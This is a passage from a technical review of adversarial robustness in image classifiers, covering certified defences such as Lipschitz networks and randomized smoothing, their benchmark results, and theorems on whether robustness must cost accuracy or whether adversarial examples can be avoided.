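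*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that training with tighter bounds consistently gives worse results than training with plain intervals, although one would expect the opposite. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the training loss less continuous and so harder to minimise. The leading methods now train on a weighted mix of the interval loss and a loss on attacked images, and do the more exact checking afterwards. Melis and colleagues replace the loss on attacked images with one that trains the network to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher network gives the unaltered image.

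### Networks whose outputs change slowly

A third approach builds the limit into the network. A function has a *Lipschitz constant* of L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If the scores of a classifier have this property in the ℓ2 norm, the certified radius is

(z₁ − z₂) / (L · √2)

where z₁ and z₂ are the highest and second-highest scores. The √2 is there because one change can lower the first score and raise the second. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.9, the radius is 0.64, as in the smoothing example, but this certificate takes a single run of the network and involves no chance.

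For an ordinary network, multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid L, but usually one too large to be useful. Twenty layers that can each double a change give an L of over a million. In Brau and colleagues' comparison on one CIFAR-10 image, a standard ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2 that vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24.

Designers therefore hold every layer to a Lipschitz constant of 1, often with *orthogonal* weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Training must also widen the gap between the top two class scores, because a small gap gives a small certified radius. The restriction to 1 rules out standard attention, the main operation in vision transformers, because its Lipschitz constant is infinite.

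Until recently, Lipschitz networks performed poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) replaced convolutions with shifts of some features to neighbouring positions, and used an optimiser that keeps the weight tables very nearly orthogonal. These changes made it possible to train networks with up to two billion weights. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose to 22.4%, from 14.2% for an earlier network.

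Errors in the program that applies the proof can invalidate the guarantee. A common way of estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in the published certifier for GloRo, a Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the certifier classed a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

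### Certified accuracy by norm and radius

The LipNeXt figures in the table below are from 2026, but the smoothing figures are from 2022, so smoothing may now perform better than the table shows. Newer smoothing work, such as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), still builds on diffusion denoisers. All radii are in the ℓ2 norm.

| Dataset | Radius | Method | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
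| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 (36/255) | LipNeXt | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | Diffusion smoothing | 79.3% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 (72/255) | LipNeXt | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 (108/255) | LipNeXt | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Diffusion smoothing | 65.5% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 (36/255) | LipNeXt | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | Diffusion smoothing | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet | 1 | LipNeXt | 22.4% | 41.0% |
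| ImageNet | 1 | Diffusion smoothing | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet | 2 | Diffusion smoothing | 29.5% | 60.0% |

Smoothing is clearly ahead of LipNeXt, certifying more CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 than LipNeXt does at the smaller radius of 0.42. A version of diffusion smoothing that used only CIFAR-10 images still certified 63.8% at 0.5, so outside data does not explain the lead. But LipNeXt needs only one run per image, while smoothing needs thousands, and Hu and colleagues argue that even smoothing's 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high where security is critical.

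Older smoothing methods that train a network specifically to handle noise do slightly better at large radii. In the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, the best of them reached a certified accuracy of 39.8% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1 and 30.4% on ImageNet at a radius of 2, but their clean accuracies were only 56.1% and 49.8%.

An ℓ2 certificate also gives an ℓ∞ one, because if each of n pixel values changes by at most ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is at most ε·√n. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), this conversion has produced state-of-the-art ℓ∞ guarantees. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ budget of 2.3/255, so the 65.5% certified accuracy in the table also holds at 2/255. The usual budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Even at a radius of 1, every smoothing method in the 2022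 comparison certified less than 40%, while the best adversarially trained model keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255. For ImageNet at 4/255, the required radius is 6.1, twice the largest that Carlini and colleagues tested.

### Loose proofs or weaker models

At an ℓ2 radius of 2 on ImageNet, diffusion smoothing has a certified accuracy of 29.5%, while the adversarially trained vision transformer that learned from more than a billion web images keeps 70.4% accuracy under attack. The smoothed model's clean accuracy is 60.0%, and even a perfect proof could not certify more than that. At least 10.4 points of the 40.9-point gap are therefore due to the weaker model, provided that the transformer's score holds up under better attacks. The other 30.5 points could come from either the model or the limits of the proof.

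By the same reasoning, a perfect proof could add at most 18.6 points to LipNeXt's certified accuracy at a radius of 1. Its clean accuracy is 41.0%, 50 points below the best standard model's, so the network's weakness limits its certified accuracy more than any looseness in the proof does.

Smoothing certifies a smaller radius than it could, partly for statistical reasons. The formula σ · Φ⁻¹(p) assumes that all the votes against the winner go to a single rival. If the winner has 60% and the runner-up 10%, the full formula, (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(0.6) − Φ⁻¹(0.1)), gives a radius three times as large. But the full formula requires confidence limits that hold for several classes at once, and these are wider, which shrinks the radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proposes limits that balance this loss against the gain from the full formula across small and large radii.

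Adversarially trained networks are accurate but usually hard to certify with interval methods, so a failed proof is weak evidence that an adversarial example exists. Certified training tightens the interval bounds but lowers the network's accuracy.

Better models can raise certified accuracy without any change to the proof. On a 400-class version of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. More data helps too. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks.

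## Theorems on whether robustness must cost accuracy

Robust models make more mistakes on unaltered images than standard models do, but measurements on existing models cannot rule out that a better training method might close the gap. A theorem can rule this out or show that it is possible, though only for data that meet its assumptions. Researchers have proved theorems in both directions, which differ mainly in their assumptions about the data.

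### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, or features:

- The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features equals η·y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is a small number.

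Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 features reduces the noise by a factor of √d, to 0.01, and leaves the signal at 0.03. The average is typically three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature by that amount towards the wrong label. The signal in each becomes −0.03·y, and a classifier that averages them is wrong 99.9% of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

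A more sophisticated classifier might combine the two kinds of feature, but Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every classifier. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p). The proof runs as follows:

1. In a share p of unaltered inputs, the first feature agrees with the class that the weak features come from. In the remaining share, 1 − p, the two conflict, and the weak features come from the correct class.
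2. The attack gives every input the weak features of the other class. Inputs that agreed now conflict, and inputs that conflicted now agree on the wrong label.
3. An attacked input with label +1 and a correct first feature therefore has exactly the same distribution as an unaltered, conflicting input with label −1. The classifier gives each answer equally often for both, but an answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.
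4. Suppose the classifier errs on a share a of the unaltered inputs that agree and a share c of those that conflict. Its clean error is p·a + (1 − p)·c, and its accuracy under this attack is p·c + (1 − p)·a.
5. With a clean error of at most δ, the accuracy under attack is highest when all the errors fall on conflicting inputs. Then a = 0 and c = δ/(1 − p), and the accuracy under attack is δp/(1 − p).

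For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the 1% of errors all fall on the 5% of inputs that conflict, so the classifier errs on a fifth of them. It is then right on a fifth of the 95% of inputs that the attack turns into conflicting ones, which gives 19%. The bound is steep:

| Clean accuracy at least | Robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

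More data cannot remove this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the probabilities. The limit depends on the assumptions that the attacker's budget is large enough to replace all the weak evidence for one class with evidence for the other, and that the only feature beyond the attacker's reach is sometimes wrong. If that feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone and have perfect accuracy with or without an attack.

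The construction also keeps the original label after the attack, although the altered input is statistically typical of the other class. This makes it a poor model of photographs in which a person sees no relevant change. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a problem that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly. They reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may get part of their accuracy from such patterns and lose it when they are trained not to use them.

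"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" reports some support for its theoretical construction in linear classifiers that separate handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the robust one ignored pixels whose relation to the label fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the strongly related pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding weaker pixels raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness, as in the construction. But this task is much easier than recognising objects in photographs.

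### Distances between images with different labels

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether the classes in real image collections are close enough for such a conflict. For every image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measured by the ℓ∞ norm. The smallest distances were:

| Dataset | Budget | Twice the budget | Between training images | From test to training images |
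|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, cat and bird. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicate, mislabelled or very noisy images.

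If two images with different labels were less than twice the attack budget apart, an attacker could turn both into the same picture halfway between them, and any label for that picture would be wrong for one of the two. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair of training images differs by 0.212, or 54 steps on the 0–255 scale. The attacker may change each value by only eight steps, so twice the budget is 16.

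Yang and colleagues proved that this separation is also sufficient. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and that a classifier assigns each input to the class containing the nearest image. If an attacker moves a cat photograph by less than r, the result is still less than r from the original. It is more than r from every image of another class, because the original was at least 2r from all of them, so the classifier still labels it a cat. The classifier also labels every unaltered image correctly, since each is at distance zero from its own class.

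The construction by Tsipras and colleagues lacks this separation because the noise in its weak features is unbounded, so any combination of them can occur in either class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" and comes from current training methods.

### Why existence is not enough

The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible image of a class, including images nobody has taken. A real program has only the training images. If it measures distances to those, it is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can easily be wrong. The measurements show that a new cat photograph is at least 0.220 from every training image of another class, but they don't show that it is closer than 0.220 to any training image of a cat.

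Separation is also a weak property, because any collection of sufficiently different pictures has it, even if the labels are random. Yang and colleagues found that the real labels separate the images better than random ones do, but separation alone does not show that a collection contains a pattern a network could learn and apply to new pictures.

The researchers also trained networks on the test images themselves, to find out whether ordinary designs can represent an accurate and robust classifier. On CIFAR-10, such a network classified 100% of the test images correctly without an attack and 99.99% under attack. The design therefore has enough capacity to classify these images accurately and robustly, but a network can do so by memorising the answers.

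Without access to the test images, adversarial training of the same design gave very different results on old and new images:

| CIFAR-10 network | Training images, clean | Training images, attacked | Test images, clean | Test images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 100% | 0% | 93.81% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 99.84% | 93.45% | 83.51% | 43.51% |

Adversarial training produced a network that is accurate and robust on its training images, but about half of the robustness did not carry over to new images. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem somewhat with *dropout*, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. With TRADES, the method that penalises changes in the network's output under attack, dropout raised clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69% and accuracy under ten-step PGD from 48.58% to 52.32%. These results are from single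 runs, and the network is still nine percentage points less accurate on clean images than the standard network.

Finding a classifier that is both accurate and robust may also take too much computation. Yang and colleagues cite an artificial problem, constructed by Bubeck and co-workers, in which such a classifier is much harder to compute than one that is only accurate.

### Mislabelled and ambiguous images

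The images that Yang and colleagues left out show how the argument can fail. One SVHN picture appears twice, once labelled "1" and once labelled "5". Three Restricted ImageNet pictures appear under both "cat" and "dog". No classifier can be right about both copies, even without an attack. The direct effect on accuracy is negligible, as the researchers removed only three of 73,257 training images from SVHN.

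Classes that are separated in a sample may not be separated among all photographs, however. Suppose that 1% of all photographs have the wrong label. In a collection of 60,000, a cat labelled "dog" may still be 0.2 or more from every picture labelled "cat", because no two photographs in the collection are nearly identical. The classes would then look perfectly separated. But among all the photographs that people could take, some would be almost identical to this one and labelled "cat", so the classes would not be separated and no classifier could always be right.

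Unpredictable labelling errors limit standard and robust classifiers equally, so they create no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Wrong labels do create one if faint details predict them and more obvious features do not. For example, if most of the mislabelled pictures came from one camera with a characteristic noise pattern, a standard network could learn to use that pattern, and an attacker could add or remove it. The pattern would then have the same role as the weak features in the construction by Tsipras and colleagues.

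If photographs vary continuously from clear cats to clear dogs, the classifier has to switch its answer somewhere among the ambiguous ones, and an attacker can change its answer for any picture close enough to that point. How much this matters depends on how many pictures are that close. Yang and colleagues argue that such pictures must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets, and they therefore expect that a classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on those sets. They also warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security. They did not measure distances for the full ImageNet, where many of the 1,000 classes are similar breeds of dog.

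### A cost that comes from too few examples

Training on correctly labelled altered images makes a network less accurate on unaltered ones. This is puzzling if an accurate and robust classifier exists, because the altered images add true information. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can happen even in a problem with no noise, where the true rule is perfectly accurate and robust.

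One study analyzed linear regression, in which a model predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. With fewer examples than weights, many sets of weights can fit the data exactly, and training produces the set with the smallest Euclidean length. For example, if there are three features, the true weights are (2, 0, 1), and the only training example is (0, 0, 1) with correct output 1, training produces the weights (0, 0, 1).

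Now add a second example, (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 2. The first two weights have to add up to 2, and the shortest way to achieve this is to make both equal to 1. The first weight has moved closer to its true value, from 0 to 1, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0. If the second feature varies much more than the first, this makes the predictions worse:

| Training data | Weights chosen | Error from first feature | Error from second feature | Total |
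|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example | (0, 0, 1) | 1 × 2² = 4 | 10 × 0² = 0 | 4 |
| Two examples | (1, 1, 1) | 1 × 1² = 1 | 10 × 1² = 10 | 11 |

Here the features are uncorrelated, and the average squared value is 1 for the first and 10 for the second. A third example that determined the remaining direction would reduce the error to zero.

The general theorem gives the reduction in clean error from the extra examples as

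vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

where v is the part of the true weights that the extra examples reveal, w is the part that remains unknown, and Σ is the table of average products of pairs of features. The first term is the benefit and is never negative. The second can be negative when the method, in fitting the new examples, makes wrong guesses in directions that matter. In the example, the terms are 11 and −18, so the error rises by 7. The extra examples can do no harm if all the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, or if the examples together determine every weight.

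On this account, the cost should shrink as data grow. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training narrowed with more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues, however, had found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few images and lowered it when there were many, most clearly on handwritten digits. Both experiments were limited by the size of existing datasets, so neither shows what happens with unlimited data.

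Labels are expensive, but the extra images do not need human labels. An earlier paper by the same group, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), illustrates this with points on a staircase. A standard model fits a straight line through a few points and is nearly right everywhere. A robust model has to fit the flat steps near those points, which distorts its curve elsewhere. *Robust self-training* corrects the distortion in three steps:

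1. Train a standard model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label a large number of unlabelled ones.
3. Train a robust model on both sets.

Robust self-training removed most of the loss of accuracy in the staircase problem. The 2020 paper proves that in noiseless linear regression it has no higher clean error than standard training and achieves the lowest possible robust error. On CIFAR-10, with unlabelled photographs from a larger collection, robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy over ordinary adversarial training for every size of labelled set, with the largest gains for the smallest sets.

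The proof concerns linear regression, so the evidence for networks is experimental. That evidence agrees with the large gains researchers have since made with synthetic images. But even with 100 million synthetic images, a small robust network remains about six percentage points less accurate on clean images than a similar standard one. Under the finite-data account, the remaining gap could be due to the limits of synthetic images, because the generator that produces them was itself trained on a finite collection.

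### A trade-off where the classes meet

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, proved a trade-off between accuracy and robustness for data without a gap between the classes. In their setting, an input determines only the probability that its label is 1. The most accurate classifier predicts 1 wherever that probability is at least one half. It is vulnerable on inputs within the attack radius r of any point where its prediction changes.

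Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each has one of two labels. In an interval of width h, the more likely label is the opposite of the one around it, and its probability exceeds one half by about h. A classifier that ignores the interval gives the less likely label for a share h of all inputs and loses about h in accuracy on each, which lowers its overall accuracy by about h². A classifier that follows the interval exposes a share of about r to attack, where r is the distance an attacker can move an input. If r = 0.01, ignoring an interval of width 0.05 lowers accuracy under attack by 0.0025 and following it lowers it by 0.01, so a robust classifier should ignore the interval. For a width of 0.2, the losses are 0.04 and 0.01, so it should follow the interval. The classifier with the highest accuracy in the absence of attacks follows both intervals.

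The theorem concerns *rates*, the speed at which a learning method can bring its error down to the lowest possible clean error as the number of examples n grows. It identifies attack radii at which no method can guarantee both the best clean rate and the best adversarial rate. If the probability is equally smooth in every direction, these are radii that shrink towards zero as n grows, but more slowly than

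n^(−(β + 1)/(2β + d))

where d is the number of features and β measures the smoothness. Zhang and colleagues work out a case with d = 1, β = 1 and r = n^(−1/2). The figures below apply their formulas to a million examples, with a radius of 0.001 and all constant factors set to 1:

| Method | Extra error, clean | Extra error, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best clean rate | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Best adversarial rate | 0.56% | 0.56% |

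The extra error is the amount above the lowest possible clean error. The ratio between the two figures under attack is n^(1/24), which is 1.8 for a million examples and only 3.2 for a trillion. The trade-off exists but grows very slowly in this case, and both methods eventually reach the lowest possible error because the radius shrinks.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The inputs fill the whole range of possible feature values, with no empty regions.
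- The probability of label 1 may change abruptly in at least one direction. In that direction, a move of length t can change it by up to a constant times t^β, with β at most 1.
- The share of inputs whose probability lies within t of one half is at most a constant times t^α, and α times β is less than 1. This allows many inputs to be close to undecided.
- The rates are guarantees for the worst problem that meets these conditions, so a particular problem may be easier.

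The first assumption is clearly false for photographs. Most combinations of pixel values look like random noise, and photographs make up a tiny fraction of them. Yang and colleagues measured wide gaps between the classes in collections of photographs, and the theorem does not apply where a gap is wider than the attacker can cross. The theorem is therefore relevant to image classification only to the extent that real classes blend into each other.

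### Adversarially trained transformers

A second result from 2026 shows a loss of clean accuracy even with unlimited data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a simplified transformer that receives labelled examples together with the input to be classified, and adapts to them without changing its weights. The inputs come from two overlapping Gaussian distributions, one for each class, and the attacker can change each input only by a limited ℓ2 distance.

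When the features are uncorrelated, the most accurate classifier gives each feature a weight of

μ/λ

where μ is the feature's average signal and λ is its variance. The most robust classifier uses μ/(λ + τ) instead, where τ grows with the attacker's budget. A faint but very steady feature has a small μ and a tiny λ, so it gets a large weight in the first formula and a small one in the second.

Suppose one feature has a signal of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a signal of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01. For an ℓ2 budget of about 0.54, τ is 1, and the formulas give:

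| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 1 and 20 | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Most robust | 0.5 and 0.198 | 86.0% | 69.2% |

The faint feature plays the same role as the weak features in the 2018 construction. It is the better predictor of the label, but the attacker's budget is more than twice its signal.

Kumano proved that adversarial training leads the transformer to the robust formula and therefore lowers its clean accuracy, unless all features that carry a signal have the same variance. When the variances are equal, adding τ shrinks all the weights in the same proportion and changes no answers. The theorem assumes unlimited training tasks and examples, enough layers, and training that finds the lowest possible loss. It also assumes that all tasks share signals and variances up to a rotation, and that the budget is too small to cancel the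 whole signal. Because the two clouds overlap, the data again lack the separation that Yang and colleagues found in images.

Kumano also tested ordinary six-layer transformers on two-class photo classification tasks whose classes were not in the training data. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered average clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference smaller than the typical variation between runs, and robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. These losses are compatible with the theorem, but they could equally come from too little data, as Raghunathan and colleagues would predict.

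### How far the boundary has to move

Some of the accuracy loss may come from restricting the classifier to a simple form. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) report in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* that Nakkiran argued in 2019 that robustness conflicts with simplicity, and showed that linear classifiers face a severe trade-off on a particular problem. They place the 2018 construction in the same category, but the bound from that construction applies to classifiers of every kind. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that simplicity explains the loss in deep networks, which are flexible enough to fit even random labels.

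Morris and colleagues studied how much accuracy a completely flexible classifier has to give up to be robust. They compared the decision boundary of the most accurate classifier with that of the most robust one for a perturbation budget ε. The distance between the two boundaries is at most a constant times ε if the accurate boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. The two classifiers therefore give different answers only in a thin strip along the boundary, where the most accurate classifier has low confidence anyway.

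This result is consistent with the theorem by Zhang and colleagues because Morris and colleagues add the assumption that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other with distance from the boundary. That rules out the many regions where the two classes are almost equally likely and an accurate classifier changes its prediction to match the slightly likelier class, while a robust one does not.

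The result is hard to apply to images because of its constants. For a smooth boundary, the constant typically grows in proportion to the number of features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at a budget of 8/255 the limit on the distance is about 96 times another unknown constant, while each pixel value can change by at most 1. A version of the theorem for finite data guarantees the same closeness if the number of examples is at least about ε^(−1.5d), which for CIFAR-10 at the same budget is more than 10^6,900 images. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the proof does not cover any dataset that could exist.

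## Theorems on whether adversarial examples can be avoided

Some theorems address whether a robust classifier can exist at all and, if one does, how much data, how large a network and how much computing time it takes to find it. Others address how much accuracy a robust classifier has to give up.

### Small error regions on a sphere

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied a task in which they knew exactly where the data lie. The two classes are spheres in 500 dimensions, both centered on the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. But a version of PGD that stays on the sphere found misclassified points that were, on average, only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

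The researchers proved that any classifier that errs on a fixed share of the inner sphere has an error close to a typical point. For an error region that covers 1% of the surface, the argument runs as follows:

1. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions.
2. Across the sphere, each coordinate roughly follows a bell curve with that standard deviation. The 1% of points with the highest first coordinate therefore have values above 2.33/√n, or 0.10.
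3. These points form a cap around one pole. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it has to move only about 0.10 to enter the cap.
4. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes expand least, shows that no other region of the same area is farther from the remaining points on average. If the errors are arranged in any other way, they are at least as close.

The distance shrinks as the dimension grows:

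| Dimensions | Distance to a 1% error region | Distance to a one-in-a-million error region |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 0.042 | 0.086 |
| 150,528 (an ImageNet photograph) | 0.006 | 0.012 |

Reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on 500-dimensional data. Whenever they could measure a network's error rate, its nearest errors were about as far away as the theorem allows.

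The theorem assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly and that the classifier makes some errors. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) point out that an accurate and robust classifier for this task is easy to build, because it only has to measure a point's distance from the origin. One of the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained, which squares its internal values, learned a perfect solution when trained on unlimited data.

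Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and even handwritten digits behave differently from points that are. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of MNIST digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3. A classifier could therefore be much more robust on MNIST without making fewer errors.

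### From the sphere to the space of images

The sphere is one case of *concentration of measure*. A distribution has this property if, for any region that holds at least half of the probability, almost all points are close to that region. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved that for any such distribution, a classifier with a constant error rate, such as 1%, has errors close to most inputs. Expanding the error region by a short distance makes it cover half of the probability, and a second short expansion makes it cover nearly all of it. Many standard distributions have this property, including Gaussians, and also any distribution with independent features if distance is the number of features changed. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images have it.

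Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for errors on unaltered inputs. They considered the cube that contains every possible image with n pixel values between 0 and 1. For any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, the share of inputs that it misclassifies or that have an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε is at least

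1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the class's highest probability density, relative to an even spread over the cube. The exponent includes a correction from Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.

If a class were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and at least 99.3% of its inputs would be vulnerable at ε = 1. A perturbation of that size, distributed evenly, changes each value in a CIFAR-10 image by 4.6 steps on the 0–255 scale and each value in an ImageNet photograph by less than one step. The same formula applies to the ℓ∞ norm but is far less useful there, because at ε = 8/255 it gives a negative number even when U is 1 and so guarantees nothing.

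Photographs are spread very unevenly through the cube. If a CIFAR-10 class filled a box half as wide as the cube in each of the 3,072 directions, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would give a positive number only for ε above 26. A change that large could move every value by nearly half its range, which is enough to turn most photographs plain grey.

Shafahi and colleagues also showed that adding pixels does not by itself make adversarial examples harder to avoid. If every pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a b × b block of identical pixels, the ℓ2 change needed to defeat the best possible classifier grows exactly b-fold, so the change per pixel stays the same. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable than classifiers for enlarged digits with almost the same number of pixels, even after adversarial training. The researchers attribute much of this difference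 to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the norm.

Other proofs make assumptions about the network. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. Training changes those weights, so the result does not directly apply to trained networks.

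### Data that occupy very little space

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all of its probability in a region whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε). They call such data concentrated, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer *localised*, because concentration of measure describes nearly the opposite.

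The proof relies on how volume behaves in high dimensions. An input is safe only if it lies at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In 3,072 dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by 1% leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume. The safe inputs therefore occupy a tiny part of the region, and a classifier can be robust only if nearly all the real data lie in that part.

Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the classes are well separated as well as localised. Localisation alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small region. In one of their examples, the first class lies within 0.1 of a single point on a high-dimensional sphere, at distances spread evenly from 0 to 0.1, and the second covers the rest of the sphere. A classifier with a flat boundary separates the two. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.01 defeats this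 classifier on about a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second. The impossibility theorems do not rule out such a classifier, because the density of the first class has no upper limit.

Pal and colleagues infer that natural images must be localised, since human vision is quite robust. Salvatore and colleagues give more direct evidence, estimating that the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 dimensions. The gaps Yang and colleagues measured suggest that the classes are also well separated, at least in existing datasets.

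Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation in three collections of images: vegetable seeds, dishes of food, and AI-generated pictures labelled by the program that made them. They fitted a box around each class and computed its volume. For the seeds, the average side of the box, as a fraction of the cube's side, fell from 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 × 96. With boxes this small, the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee that adversarial examples exist. But the boxes may be too small, because the team had only 300 original photographs per kind of seed and generated the rest by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering them. They also did not measure whether the classes were far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

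In the same study, images became easier to attack as their resolution rose. The team trained 192 networks on the three collections, with and without defences, at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed for an attack to succeed on 90% of images. From the lowest resolution to the highest, the change needed fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for generated pictures.

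Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this comes from geometry, the images or the networks. It is unlikely to limit all classifiers, because one could shrink each large image by averaging blocks of pixels and give the result to a robust low-resolution network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so the combined classifier would be at least as hard to attack as the low-resolution network alone. But it would lose the fine detail that helps high-resolution networks classify unaltered images.

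### The cost in training examples

Even if a robust classifier exists, there may be too little training data to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two classes that form Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at opposite points θ and −θ. The learner has to estimate θ from labelled examples.

Suppose an input has 160,000 features, about as many as the pixel values in an ImageNet photograph. Each feature has a signal of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 10. A learner can use a single example from the first class as its weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but the errors largely cancel when the classifier adds up all the features, and it labels more than 99.9% of new inputs correctly.

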